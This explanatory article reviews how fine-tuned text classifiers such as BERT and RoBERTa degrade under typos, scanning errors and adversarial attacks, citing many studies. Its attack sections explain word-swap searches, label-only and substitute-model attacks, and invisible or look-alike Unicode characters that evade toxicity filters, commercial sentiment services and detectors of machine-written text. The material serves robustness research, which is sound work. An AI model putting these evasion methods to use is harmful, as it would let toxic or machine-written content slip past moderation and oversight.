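# How well fine-tuned text classifiers withstand heavy noise, adversarial attacks and deceptive text

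## What does a fine-tuned encoder do with a text, and what counts as noise or attack?

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into a fixed set of classes. A mail filter separates spam from legitimate mail, a moderation system flags probable misinformation, and a natural language inference program determines whether one sentence follows from another. For most of the time since 2018, the usual tool for these tasks has been a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a neural network, of a type called a transformer, that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers). Generative models, such as those behind chatbots, instead produce text word by word. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on labelled examples of one task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder that later ones built on. RoBERTa and DeBERTa refine it, and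 ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), accepts inputs of up to 8,192 words and word pieces.

Fine-tuned text classifiers are accurate on clean text, but they can fail when the text is garbled by accident, altered to flip the classifier's answer, or written to mislead. How badly they fail, and what helps, depends on which of these happened.

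### From characters to a probability

*Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from the open-model host Hugging Face, follows the review "I hate this so much!" through a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT trained here on sentences from film reviews.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words, word pieces and punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The review has six tokens, and the tokenizer adds a start marker and an end marker, which makes eight numbers: 101, 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999, 102. The network receives only these numbers, and 5223, the number for "hate", contains no information about how the word is spelled. BERT's list has 30,000 entries, too few for every English word, so the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. In a Stanford tutorial, "Hugging" becomes "Hu" and "gging". A typo can also break a familiar word into unfamiliar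 pieces.

Each token number then selects a vector, 768 numbers long in this model, and the network adds information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (twelve in the base version of BERT, which has 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters). Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the other tokens, on both sides, so changing one token can shift every vector in the text.

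Last comes the classification layer. In BERT's version it takes the final vector at the start marker, $C$, as a summary of the whole text and multiplies it by a table of weights $W$ with one row per class. The result is one raw score $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the review, the raw scores are 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, here 7.5156. The probability of positive is therefore $1/(1+e^{7.5156})$, about 0.0005, and the classifier answers "negative" with probability 0.9995. This doesn't mean that answers given at 0.9995 are right 99.95% of the time. How closely a classifier's probabilities match its actual accuracy is called calibration.

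Most of what the encoder does with a text is learned before fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict them from the rest. They replaced most of the picked tokens with a blank, but one in ten with a random token. The pretraining text therefore already contains some random corruption, about 1.5% of tokens, but as whole wrong tokens rather than misspellings.

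Fine-tuning adds the table $W$, which for two classes contains 1,536 new numbers, to the existing 110 million. It adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label $y$. This also trains the start marker's vector to summarize the sentence for classification, since the vector is not a meaningful summary before fine-tuning. Training takes at most a few hours on a single graphics processor and produces a function that is accurate on texts resembling the training examples. However, no term in the loss ties the prediction for a text to the prediction for a rewording of it, which makes most of the failures described below possible.

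### Why such classifiers remain in use

Large generative models can do the same sorting from a written instruction, without fine-tuning, but they cost more. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public datasets. On short film-review phrases, BERT reached a macro-F1 of 94.4 (a score out of 100 that gives each class equal weight). Claude matched that only with worked examples in its prompt, and GPT-4o reached 90.5. A million requests cost $5 to $8 with the encoders and $192 to $600 with the generative models. But on full-length film reviews the best generative model led by 1.6 points, and GPT-4o's median response was faster than RoBERTa's.

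Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option and need no training. One such model matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, at a median cost of about $50 per million texts, but on only 4 of the 38 where the published method had trained on the task's own labels. With 500 training labels, fine-tuned encoders closed a median 59% of the gap between the untrained model and the published method, and a fine-tuned open model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. So the accuracy advantage now comes more from fine-tuning than from using an encoder. The main reasons to choose an encoder are price, speed and the option of running it on one's own hardware.

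On some narrow tasks, a fine-tuned encoder still does much better than an untrained model. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, sorted 900 Reddit comments by whether they repeated a false claim, corrected it or did neither. RoBERTa had a macro-F1 score of 0.62 out of 1, and the best of seven untrained models scored 0.50.

### Noise, attack and deception

A classifier reads a text $x$, whose correct label is $y$, and gives the answer $f(x)$. Random corruption turns $x$ into $x'$ by a chance process that doesn't depend on $f$. Examples are typing errors, scanning errors and faulty speech transcription. In an adversarial change, someone searches for an $x'$ close to $x$ that makes this particular classifier answer wrongly.

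A classifier can handle random noise almost perfectly and still fail under attack, because noise tests its average case and an attack tests its worst. Suppose there are 200 ways to make a small change to a review, and the classifier gets two of the resulting texts wrong. A random change then fools it 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try all 200 will always succeed.

Noise and attacks differ in how the text was changed, which may not be apparent from the altered text. "I haet this so much!" may be a typing slip or the result of a search for a change that fools the classifier. Deliberate evasion of text classifiers is older than encoders, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. Its taxonomy covers only attacks, not accidental failures.

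Deceptive input is fluent text written to lead a reader or a classifier to a false conclusion, such as a paid review by someone who never saw the film, or an invented news report. It may contain no misspellings or odd words, and there is usually no genuine original to compare it with. Its correct label is "fake" from the start, and the evidence for that label may lie outside the text, unlike the evidence for a typo.

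### What makes an example adversarial

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, give a standard formal definition. Take a text $s$ that the classifier gets right. An altered text $s'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\mathrm{sim}(s, s') \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad f(s') \ne f(s),$$

where sim is some measure of similarity and $t$ a threshold. A common choice is to have a second network turn both texts into vectors $u$ and $v$ and to compute the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Other measures compare the vectors of the individual words that changed.

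Whether a text counts as an adversarial example depends largely on the similarity threshold, which varies between papers. Of the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues examined, one requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, another only 0.2, and a third sets no minimum. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) therefore proposed a unified definition, under which a successful example must both fool the model and satisfy a stated set of linguistic constraints.

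All of this assumes, though the formula doesn't state it, that $s'$ has the same correct label as $s$. If a competent reader would now label the text differently, the classifier is right to change its answer. *Adversarial natural language processing*, a 2025 review of the field by Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, gets this wrong. It illustrates word-level attacks, which are supposed to preserve the overall meaning, by changing "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible", where a sentiment classifier should switch from positive to negative.

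Researchers leave the check to a similarity score because human judgements are slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains. The score comes from a model that also makes mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that when the similarity model wrongly accepts a text whose meaning has changed, there is no reason to expect the classifier's answer to stay the same, and the flaw lies in the similarity model. Studies have found that published attacks often fail to preserve the correct label.

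### What the attacker may see and do

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, what they can see of the classifier and how often they may query it. The attacker may be allowed to change characters, words or whole sentences, usually up to a set limit. NIST distinguishes several levels of access to describe what the attacker can see.

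An attacker with white-box access has the classifier itself and can compute gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's vector gives the direction in which a small shift would raise the loss fastest. Changing the text can't shift a vector slightly, so the attacker has to find another token whose vector lies roughly in that direction and then check whether the swap works.

With black-box access, the attacker can only send in texts and see the output. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can delete each word in turn and see how far the probability of the current answer falls. In the film review, deleting "hate" would presumably lower the 0.9995 most, so the attacker would look for substitutes for that word. If the service returns only the label, the attacker usually can't tell whether a change has helped, since the answer stays the same until it flips. The attacker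 can instead start from a heavily altered text that already fools the classifier and work back towards the original.

An attacker can also avoid querying the target during the search by training a substitute classifier, using its gradients to find adversarial texts, and then sending those texts to the target. Fine-tuned encoders are probably quite vulnerable to this because so many of them start from the same few public models.

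The query limit matters because the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of words replaced. A text of 20 words with 50 candidate substitutes for each allows 1,000 single swaps and 475,000 double ones. Practical attacks therefore choose substitutes one word at a time. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries across all kinds of data.

NIST considers black-box attacks more realistic, while white-box attacks test the worst case, including an attacker who knows which defence is in place. Testing against such an attacker matters because, as NIST notes, defences have repeatedly looked sound under weak threat models until stronger attacks broke them.

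### How to measure robustness

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test texts right. An attacker then attacks those 900 and skips the other 100, which the classifier already gets wrong. After the attack, the classifier still gets 90 right. The table compares this invented case with a real one from *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, in which Wang and Lin (2025) attacked BERT on film-review sentences using TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms.

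| Measure | Calculation | Invented case | BERT, from Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | right before attack ÷ all texts | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% | 91.54% |
| Accuracy under attack | right after attack ÷ all texts | 90 ÷ 1,000 = 9% | 6.59% |
| Attack success rate | answers flipped ÷ right before attack | 810 ÷ 900 = 90% | 92.80% |

Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, so any two of these figures give the third. One figure alone can mislead. A classifier that falls from 60% to 30% accuracy has an attack success rate of 50%, while one that falls from 95% to 40% has a rate of 58%. The second classifier looks worse on attack success rate, even though it is more accurate both before and after the attack.

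Wang and Lin also count queries, since more queries make an attack easier to notice and cost more to run. TextFooler needed about 90 per text. TextBugger, which also makes small misspellings, needed about 41 and left BERT with 28.08% accuracy, four times its accuracy under TextFooler. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on the attack and its limits as well as the classifier. It is also optimistic, because a better search may succeed on a text where TextFooler failed.

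Random noise involves no search for changes that fool the classifier, so the measure is accuracy at a stated noise rate, averaged over many random draws. The noise rate is the share of characters or words that are corrupted.

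## How does accuracy fall as random noise increases?

Much of the damage from typos happens in the tokenizer, before the text reaches the network. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, splits any word that isn't in its list of tokens. It takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remaining letters until none are left. This works badly for typos, though it works well for correctly spelled words that are missing from the list, such as "communicates", which becomes "communicate" and "##s" (the hash marks show that a piece continues a word).

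### How one typo breaks a word

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give an example from a film review: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". The clean text has 13 tokens. Four wrong keys turn "its", "and", "rather" and "nature" into "8ts", "abd", "rathee" and "natuee", which replaces four tokens with eight mostly unrelated ones and brings the total to 17. "Natuee" becomes "nat", "##ue" and "##e", while "rathee" becomes "rat" and "##hee". BERT has learned vectors for "nat" and "rat", but they have nothing to do with "nature" or "rather". Deleting the same four words would have removed four tokens and left the other nine unchanged.

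Some typos do little harm. Adding a third "s" to the end of "robustness" keeps the tokens "robust" and "##ness" and adds one more. But mistyping the last letter of "inspire" as "d" replaces its single token with "ins", "##pi" and "##rd". Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), who give both examples in *Adv-BERT*, found that inserted letters hurt BERT least and mistyped keys hurt it most.

The four typos in the film review affect only about 5% of its characters but a third of its words. If each character is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a word of $n$ letters has no errors with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a six-letter word, that probability is 53% at a 10% character noise rate and 12% at 30%. So "10% noise" misspells nearly half of all six-letter words if the rate is per character, but one word in ten if it is per word. Published studies use both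 conventions, and their results look contradictory until one converts them to the same scale.

Ordinary writing contains less noise than many of these tests. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) measured error rates in hand-corrected texts. Errors affected 4.7% of tokens in English essays by native-speaking students, 7% to 12% in writing by learners of English, 16% in Czech web discussions and 22% in essays by learners of Czech. These figures include grammar and punctuation errors as well as spelling errors.

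### One curve for missing words, many for typos

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how steep the decline is and whether it is the same across models. They tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. All nine are encoders with 23 to 335 million parameters, and several are built on BERT. They also tested 18 generative models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

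The main experiments used four kinds of noise: replacing characters at random, deleting whole words, hitting neighbouring keys, and confusing letters as scanners do (reading "rn" as "m", for example). The noise rate $\varepsilon$ ran from 0 to 50% of characters or words. For the embedding models, the score $\rho$ was the correlation between the similarity of two sentences' vectors and people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. Tao and colleagues then fitted this curve to each model:

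$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1-A)$$

The left side is the share of the clean score that remains. The decay rate $k$ sets how fast that share falls, and $1-A$ is the share that remains however much noise is added. For the nine embedding models, $A$ was about 1, so the curve reduces to $e^{-k\varepsilon}$. With $k = 1.5$, a model keeps $e^{-0.15}$, or 86%, of its score when 10% of the words are missing, and $e^{-0.45}$, or 64%, when 30% are missing. The table compares the fitted curves with the measured values.

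| Noise | Decay rate $k$ | Kept at 10%, from curve | Kept at 10%, measured | Kept at 30%, from curve | Kept at 30%, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 1.41 to 1.57 | 85–87% | 87–89% | 62–66% | 63–65% |
| Replaced characters | 5.68 to 8.70 | 42–57% | 51–63% | 7–18% | – |

When words are deleted, accuracy falls along nearly the same curve for all nine models, and the curve fits the data well. Accuracy varies more between models when characters are replaced, and the curve overstates the accuracy loss at 10% noise by several points, so its values at 30% are only a rough guide.

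Tao and colleagues trace the difference to the tokenizer. They measured token distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, divided by the clean sequence's length. At a 10% noise rate, deleting words gave a distance of about 0.1, while replacing characters gave 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the tokenizer. Tokenizers split misspelled words differently, so models with different tokenizers receive differently damaged input. Consistent with this, the spread in accuracy between models (standard deviation divided by the mean) under character noise was 14.2% across all nine models, but only 5.6% among models sharing one tokenizer and 8.6% among those sharing another. When they kept the share of wrong characters fixed but grouped them into blocks of twelve, the token distance halved and the spread across models fell to 5.6%.

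The tokenizer explains the spread better than it explains why scores fall so steeply under character noise. A 10% character noise rate misspells 41% of five-letter words. According to the word curve, deleting 41% of the words would leave $e^{-1.5 \times 0.41}$, or 54%, of the score, which is within the measured range for character noise. So a misspelled word seems to lower these models' scores about as much as a missing one, and character noise looks so much worse mainly because a word has several characters that can go wrong.

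The shared word curve comes from training. Tao and colleagues tested eight pretrained encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and found decay rates for deleted words from 2.1 to 9.7. After all eight received the same short contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart, their rates fell between 1.41 and 1.57. Under character noise, the same training only reduced the spread from 29.7% to 13.0%. The split was milder in the generative models, with a spread of 2.0% for deleted words and 4.8% for replaced characters. Those figures are based on how far noise shifted the model's probabilities for the next token.

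The study didn't test fine-tuned classifiers, so applying its results to them is partly inference. They use the same tokenizers, so typos must break words in the same way. The decay rates probably differ, because fine-tuning for classification rewards correct labels rather than similar vectors for similar sentences. A classifier can also tolerate a good deal of noise without losing accuracy, since its answer changes only when another class scores higher. The study's closest test, which used no fine-tuning, assigned each news story to the topic with the nearest average vector. When words were missing, the nine models again declined by similar amounts, with a spread of 1.7%.

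### Fine-tuned classifiers under typos

Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) directly measured accuracy at different typo rates in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*. They fine-tuned each model on 24,000 clean examples and tested it on texts with simulated typing errors. One task was to label film-review sentences positive or negative. The other was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy in percent at each typo rate. PIXEL is a model that reads text as an image.

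| Task | Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| Film reviews | PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Inference | BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Inference | RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| Inference | PIXEL | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |

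The accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa falls steadily as noise increases, without a sudden collapse at any noise level. Náplava and colleagues saw a similar, roughly linear decline in performance on parsing, name recognition and translation as the share of tokens with errors rose to 30%.

Accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to accuracy on noisy text. On film reviews, RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.6 points when the text is clean and by 12.6 points at 40% typos. Guessing would give 50% on this task, so the margin above 50% is more informative. At 40% typos, BERT keeps 56% of that margin and RoBERTa keeps 82%. The multilingual version of BERT starts 2 points behind the English one and ends 5 points ahead. RoBERTa's advantage may come from its larger pretraining corpus, which presumably contains more misspelled text, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

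The typo rate here is most likely the share of words with typos, rather than the share of characters. At a 40% rate, BERT's film-review inputs had 30% more tokens, about the same increase as in the sentence from Kumar and colleagues, where a third of the words were misspelled. If 40% of characters had typos, only 8% of five-letter words would remain intact, and the input should grow far more.

On that reading, the new figures agree fairly well with the early ones. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues replaced characters with ones from neighbouring keys and tested BERT on the same film-review sentences. Its F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.70 at character rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, which misspell about 12%, 23% and 41% of five-letter words. At comparable word rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, Tang and colleagues measured accuracies of 87.5%, 84.2% and 73.5%. The results differ partly because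 Kumar and colleagues also added noise to the training data. In their experiment, F1 fell to 0.49 at a character rate of 22.5%.

Two other early studies are often cited as evidence that BERT is fragile, and both need careful reading. Sun and colleagues report that typos in randomly chosen words cut accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 86.1% with one typo and to 39.3% with ten. Random noise shouldn't push a two-class classifier that far below 50%. Accuracy fell so low because the program picked the words at random but then searched for the most damaging typo in each, so the test is partly an attack. The study does show that the damage depends on which word contains the typo, a difference that random noise averages out. One typo in the word with the largest gradient (the word to which the loss is most sensitive) reduced accuracy to 69.0%, while one in the word with the smallest gradient left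 it at 91.7%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on randomly changed text. A single character-level change per text lowered BERT's accuracy at sorting questions by type by 15.8 points, averaged over seven kinds of change, and RoBERTa's by 17.1. Allowing up to four changes increased BERT's drop only to 18.3 points. On film reviews, one random change lowered BERT's accuracy by 17.4 points, much more than the 6.8 points that Sun and colleagues found with one typo chosen to do damage. These two results are hard to reconcile, and the results from 2026 are closer to the smaller figure.

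Even a small loss of accuracy can matter when a system acts only on confident answers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a 2026 audit of typed decision models (the untrained classifiers described earlier), reports that one such model lost an average of 0.7 to 2.2 points when 10% to 20% of words contained noise. Some of the errors were in answers that had passed a confidence threshold, set on clean text to guarantee 95% accuracy, and they pushed the accuracy of those answers below 95%. A fine-tuned competitor that led this model by 1.2 to 2.3 points on clean text ended between 2.7 points behind and 0.5 points ahead on noisy text.

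### Scanning errors come in runs

Most of these experiments scatter errors evenly, but real errors often cluster. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, tested how much clustering matters for handwriting recognition. They trained small classifiers on clean transcriptions of ancient Greek papyri, then corrupted the test texts to exact character error rates between 1% and 50%. The classifiers were a fine-tuned byte-level encoder (ByT5-small), a linear model that counts short letter sequences, a convolutional network and a shallow embedding model.

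Noise tolerance depended heavily on the task. On average, the classifiers kept 90% of their score up to a 20% error rate when telling everyday documents from literary texts, but only up to 7.5% when sorting documents into four types. Text length also mattered. At a 20% error rate, about half ($0.8^3$) of all three-letter sequences remain intact, so a 500-letter text still has some 250 of them, five times as many as an error-free 50-letter fragment.

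The researchers next ran their own recognizer on images of 373 papyri that it had never seen, and its median error rate was 22%. For each text, they also made artificial copies with the same number of errors placed at random. When classifying document type, tested on 220 of the papyri, the linear model had a macro-F1 of 0.86 on clean text, 0.82 on real recognizer output and 0.50 on the artificial copies. ByT5-small scored 0.77, 0.68 and 0.38. In the real output, three quarters of the errors were next to another error, which left more of the surrounding text intact. Too few papyri had error rates below 10% to show a difference in that range. These classifiers read letters or bytes, so the advantage of clustered errors doesn't depend on a subword tokenizer, although the block experiment by Tao and colleagues suggests that clustering also leaves more tokens intact.

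Simulated typos can exaggerate the problem in the same way. *NoiseQA* (2021) found that synthetic keyboard noise lowered a question-answering system's F1 score by 11.1 points, while natural typing errors lowered it by only 2.4. The synthetic noise corrupted about 25% of question words and the natural errors about 9%, which explains much of the gap but not all of it.

Speech-recognition errors should behave more like word noise. A recognizer usually outputs real words, so the tokens stay whole, but unlike a missing word, a wrong word can add misleading evidence. This is an inference, because neither Tang and colleagues nor Repushko and Chepel tested speech transcripts.

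### Do character-level and byte-level models escape?

If broken tokens cause much of the loss, a model that reads single characters should lose less. Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, an encoder that treats each character as a token. After the same contrastive training, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score at a 10% character noise rate, while three subword encoders kept 49% to 55%, so reading characters avoided roughly a third of the loss. All four models handled missing words about equally well.

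Other designs show similar gains. *CharacterBERT* (2020) tested a model that builds each word's vector from its letters. On a medical inference task with 40% of tokens misspelled, the model scored about 5 F1 points higher than BERT, compared with less than 1 point higher on clean text. *ByT5* (2021) found that a model that reads raw bytes lost less under every type of noise tested than mT5, a similar model that uses subwords. The byte model still did very badly on text in spaced-out capitals ("A N T S P E A K") when its training data had contained none.

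The papyrus results are less encouraging for character input. ByT5-small lost half its score on scattered errors, although the convolutional network, which also reads characters, fell only from 0.74 to 0.58. *NoiseQA* likewise found that an older question-answering model with character-level input suffered about as much from typos as BERT. Character input keeps "natuee" from being split into "nat" and other fragments, but the network still has to learn that "natuee" is close to "nature", and clean training text does little to teach this. Training on noisy text, a separate remedy, can teach it.

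PIXEL does not use characters either. It divides an image of the text into patches, and a typo changes a few of them without shifting the rest. At 40% typos it lost only 3.5% of its clean accuracy on film reviews, compared with 20.4% for BERT. But its clean accuracy was so much lower that RoBERTa beat it at every noise rate on both tasks, and on inference PIXEL matched BERT only at 40%.

PIXEL is also hard to fine-tune. Tang and colleagues trained PIXEL and BERT on the inference task, with ten runs at each of six learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training). BERT learned the task in all 60 runs. PIXEL succeeded in at most nine of the ten runs at any learning rate, and it failed every time at the lowest and highest rates. In a longer comparison, PIXEL's successful runs needed a median of 21 passes through the training data to reach their best accuracy, compared with 3 for BERT.

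Character and byte models have a different drawback, which is that their input sequences are longer. The film-review sentence has 13 subword tokens but 88 characters. Each layer of a transformer relates every position to every other, so the character version has about 46 times as many pairs to compute. *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023) reports longer training times for this reason and capped its inputs at 512 bytes, enough for most single sentences but not for a long review. Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, recommend byte models for translation when speed isn't critical. Newer designs such as the one in *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) group bytes into larger patches to reduce computation.

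### When nobody could recover the label

Noise is called extreme here when people also begin to lose the information they need to determine the label. Past that point, a fall in accuracy is no longer evidence of a fault in the classifier, because no design can recover information that the noise has removed.

Take the review "I hate this so much!" and delete "hate". What remains, "I this so much!", could come from a fan or a critic. Suppose that every review has exactly one such decisive word, that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that each word disappears with probability $\varepsilon$. The best possible classifier is right whenever the decisive word survives and guesses otherwise, so its accuracy is

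$$(1-\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

At 30% deletion this ceiling is 85%. If any one of three words is enough to determine the label, the classifier has to guess only when all three are deleted, and the ceiling rises to $1 - 0.3^3/2$, or 98.7%. A classifier that scores 80% would be 5 points below the ceiling in the first case, where most of its errors come from lost information, and almost 19 points below it in the second, where most come from weaknesses in the model.

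Studies disagree on whether long texts withstand noise better than short ones. They did in the papyrus study, as might be expected, because long texts repeat their evidence. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite with BERT, whose F1 on full-length film reviews fell from 0.93 to 0.62 at a 10% character noise rate, a steeper drop than on single sentences. One possible reason is that BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and noise splits words into more tokens, which pushes the end of a long review past that limit.

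Separating the two causes would require people to classify the corrupted texts without seeing the originals. Moradi and Samwald came closest, asking 20 participants to judge altered texts. The participants found 94% of texts with one to three minor changes, mostly misspellings, understandable and unchanged in meaning. However, they saw the original text beside the altered one, which makes a garbled word much easier to read. When the changes were deleted words, synonyms, added or removed negations and changed word order, they judged only 39% of texts to be still meaningful and consistent with the label. Another 12% needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense, so there may have been no correct label for a classifier to find.

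Sun and colleagues also tested whether people notice typos, though not how well they classify text. Ten readers had three seconds per sentence and overlooked the typo in at least 80 of 100 sentences with one error, which suggests that light noise barely disturbs reading. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reviews older psychological work showing that people read words with scrambled inner letters with high accuracy. When the words in passages were scrambled this way, a transformer model in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) answered only about one question in four. The comparison is loose because the people and the model did different tasks, but it points to a weakness in how models handle misspellings.

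When words are missing, by contrast, the nine embedding models may share a decay rate of about 1.5 partly because the information itself disappears at that rate. This would fit the training experiment, in which all eight encoders declined faster than that before training and none declined appreciably more slowly afterwards. Tao and colleagues credit the training objective. Human ratings of the damaged sentences could decide between the two explanations, but the study included none. If people's similarity ratings also drifted from the originals by about a third when 30% of the words were missing, a better model could recover little.

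## What happens when a text looks normal to people but not to the tokenizer?

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows changes to a text that readers cannot see, unlike typos or scanning errors. The Latin "a" is character 97, and the Cyrillic "а", which looks the same in most fonts, is character 1072. The 2020 version of Unicode covers 143,859 characters, including some that print nothing and some that control how nearby characters appear. Readers see the shapes a font draws, but the tokenizer works on the numbers, so two strings can look identical on screen and produce different tokens.

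Spammers used this before researchers studied it. Developers of the mail filter SpamAssassin discussed invisible characters in extortion emails in 2018.

### Four kinds of hidden change

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, distinguish four kinds of hidden change. The table shows each one applied to the word "hate" in "I hate this so much!".

| Change | Characters in the file | What the tokenizer works on | What undoes it |
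|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | "h", Cyrillic "а", "te" | a word with a foreign letter in it | replacing the letter with its Latin counterpart |
| Invisible character | "ha", a zero-width character, "te" | two fragments with an unfamiliar character between them | deleting the character |
| Reordering | "haet", plus characters that set the display order | "haet" | putting the letters in display order |
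| Deletion | "hax", a backspace, "te" | "haxte" | carrying out the backspace |

The resulting tokens depend on the tokenizer. BERT's tokenizer splits the disguised word into pieces, as it does with a typo, but if some part of the word matches no entry in its vocabulary, it replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token. RoBERTa's tokenizer starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it can represent any character. It splits the word around the two bytes of the Cyrillic letter, producing tokens that were rare in RoBERTa's mostly English pretraining text. In both cases the token for "hate" is gone, and the classifier has to label the sentence using the remaining words and some misleading fragments.

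Unlike many other attacks on text, these changes can't alter the correct label, because a person reads exactly the same words before and after.

### Early experiments

Boucher and colleagues searched for damaging changes with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from 32 randomly altered versions of a text and recombines the most damaging ones up to ten times, which takes about 350 queries. They allowed at most five changes per text in most experiments.

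A single hidden change substantially lowered the accuracy of one target, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for natural language inference. In a harder test, the attack had to make the model give a particular answer, and with five changes it succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases. However, in a third of all cases the model already gave the requested answer, and without these the success rate is about 70%. When the attacker could see only the model's answer and not its probabilities, the overall rate barely fell, to 79.6%, although label-only attacks are usually much harder. Hidden changes probably flip the answer so often that even a search with little feedback finds one that works.

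Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions also made an IBM classifier recognize up to 75% fewer toxic sentences. Invisible characters did not affect that classifier, a BERT model that finds names, or a DistilBERT model that classifies emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers ignored these characters or that the training data contained them. The first explanation is more likely for the two BERT-type models, because BERT's published code deletes most such characters before it splits the text.

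In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) tested invisible characters on 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used a free sentiment tool to find the negative words in 1,094 hateful tweets. Without searching for the most effective insertions, they added either one zero-width character in the middle of each negative word or one between each pair of adjacent letters. The changes affected 11 of the 12 services, eight of them heavily. The table gives the median negativity score from each company's sentiment service.

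| Service | Original tweets | One character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The two services built to detect offensive language held up much better. Google's median toxicity score fell from 0.95 to 0.83 at worst, and Microsoft's from 0.99 to 0.86. Pajola and Conti suspect that these services read characters rather than words, or discard characters they don't recognize.

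Their own models support this. They trained several sentiment classifiers on tweets and measured how often each one called a negative tweet positive. For a recurrent network that read whole words, one invisible character per negative word raised that error rate from 6.9% to 37.8%. A similar network that read characters was less affected, and discarding unknown characters prevented any increase. When it kept a token for unknown characters instead, its error rate rose from 7.6% to 12.5% with one invisible character per word and to 21.3% with one between every two letters.

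Look-alike letters have done the most damage to detectors of machine-written text. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) tested a RoBERTa detector on 5,000 texts generated by GPT-2, an early generative model. The detector recognized 97.44% of the original texts, but only 0.26% after they replaced every "a" and "e" with its Cyrillic look-alike. When they replaced only 1.5% of the characters, which affects perhaps one word in eleven, it recognized 13.57%. They altered the texts without querying the detector.

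The detector fails so badly partly because it can only label a text human or machine-written. Machine-written text is unusually predictable, and the detector seems to have learned to label text human when it lacks that predictability. Wolff and Wolff checked how far down GPT-2's list of guesses each actual next word came. The average rank was 14 for machine-written text, 128 for human text and 371 for machine-written text with look-alike letters. The altered text resembled neither class, and the detector labelled it human. In a small test of another detector, GROVER, the same letters cut the number of texts labelled machine-written from 19 of 20 to four.

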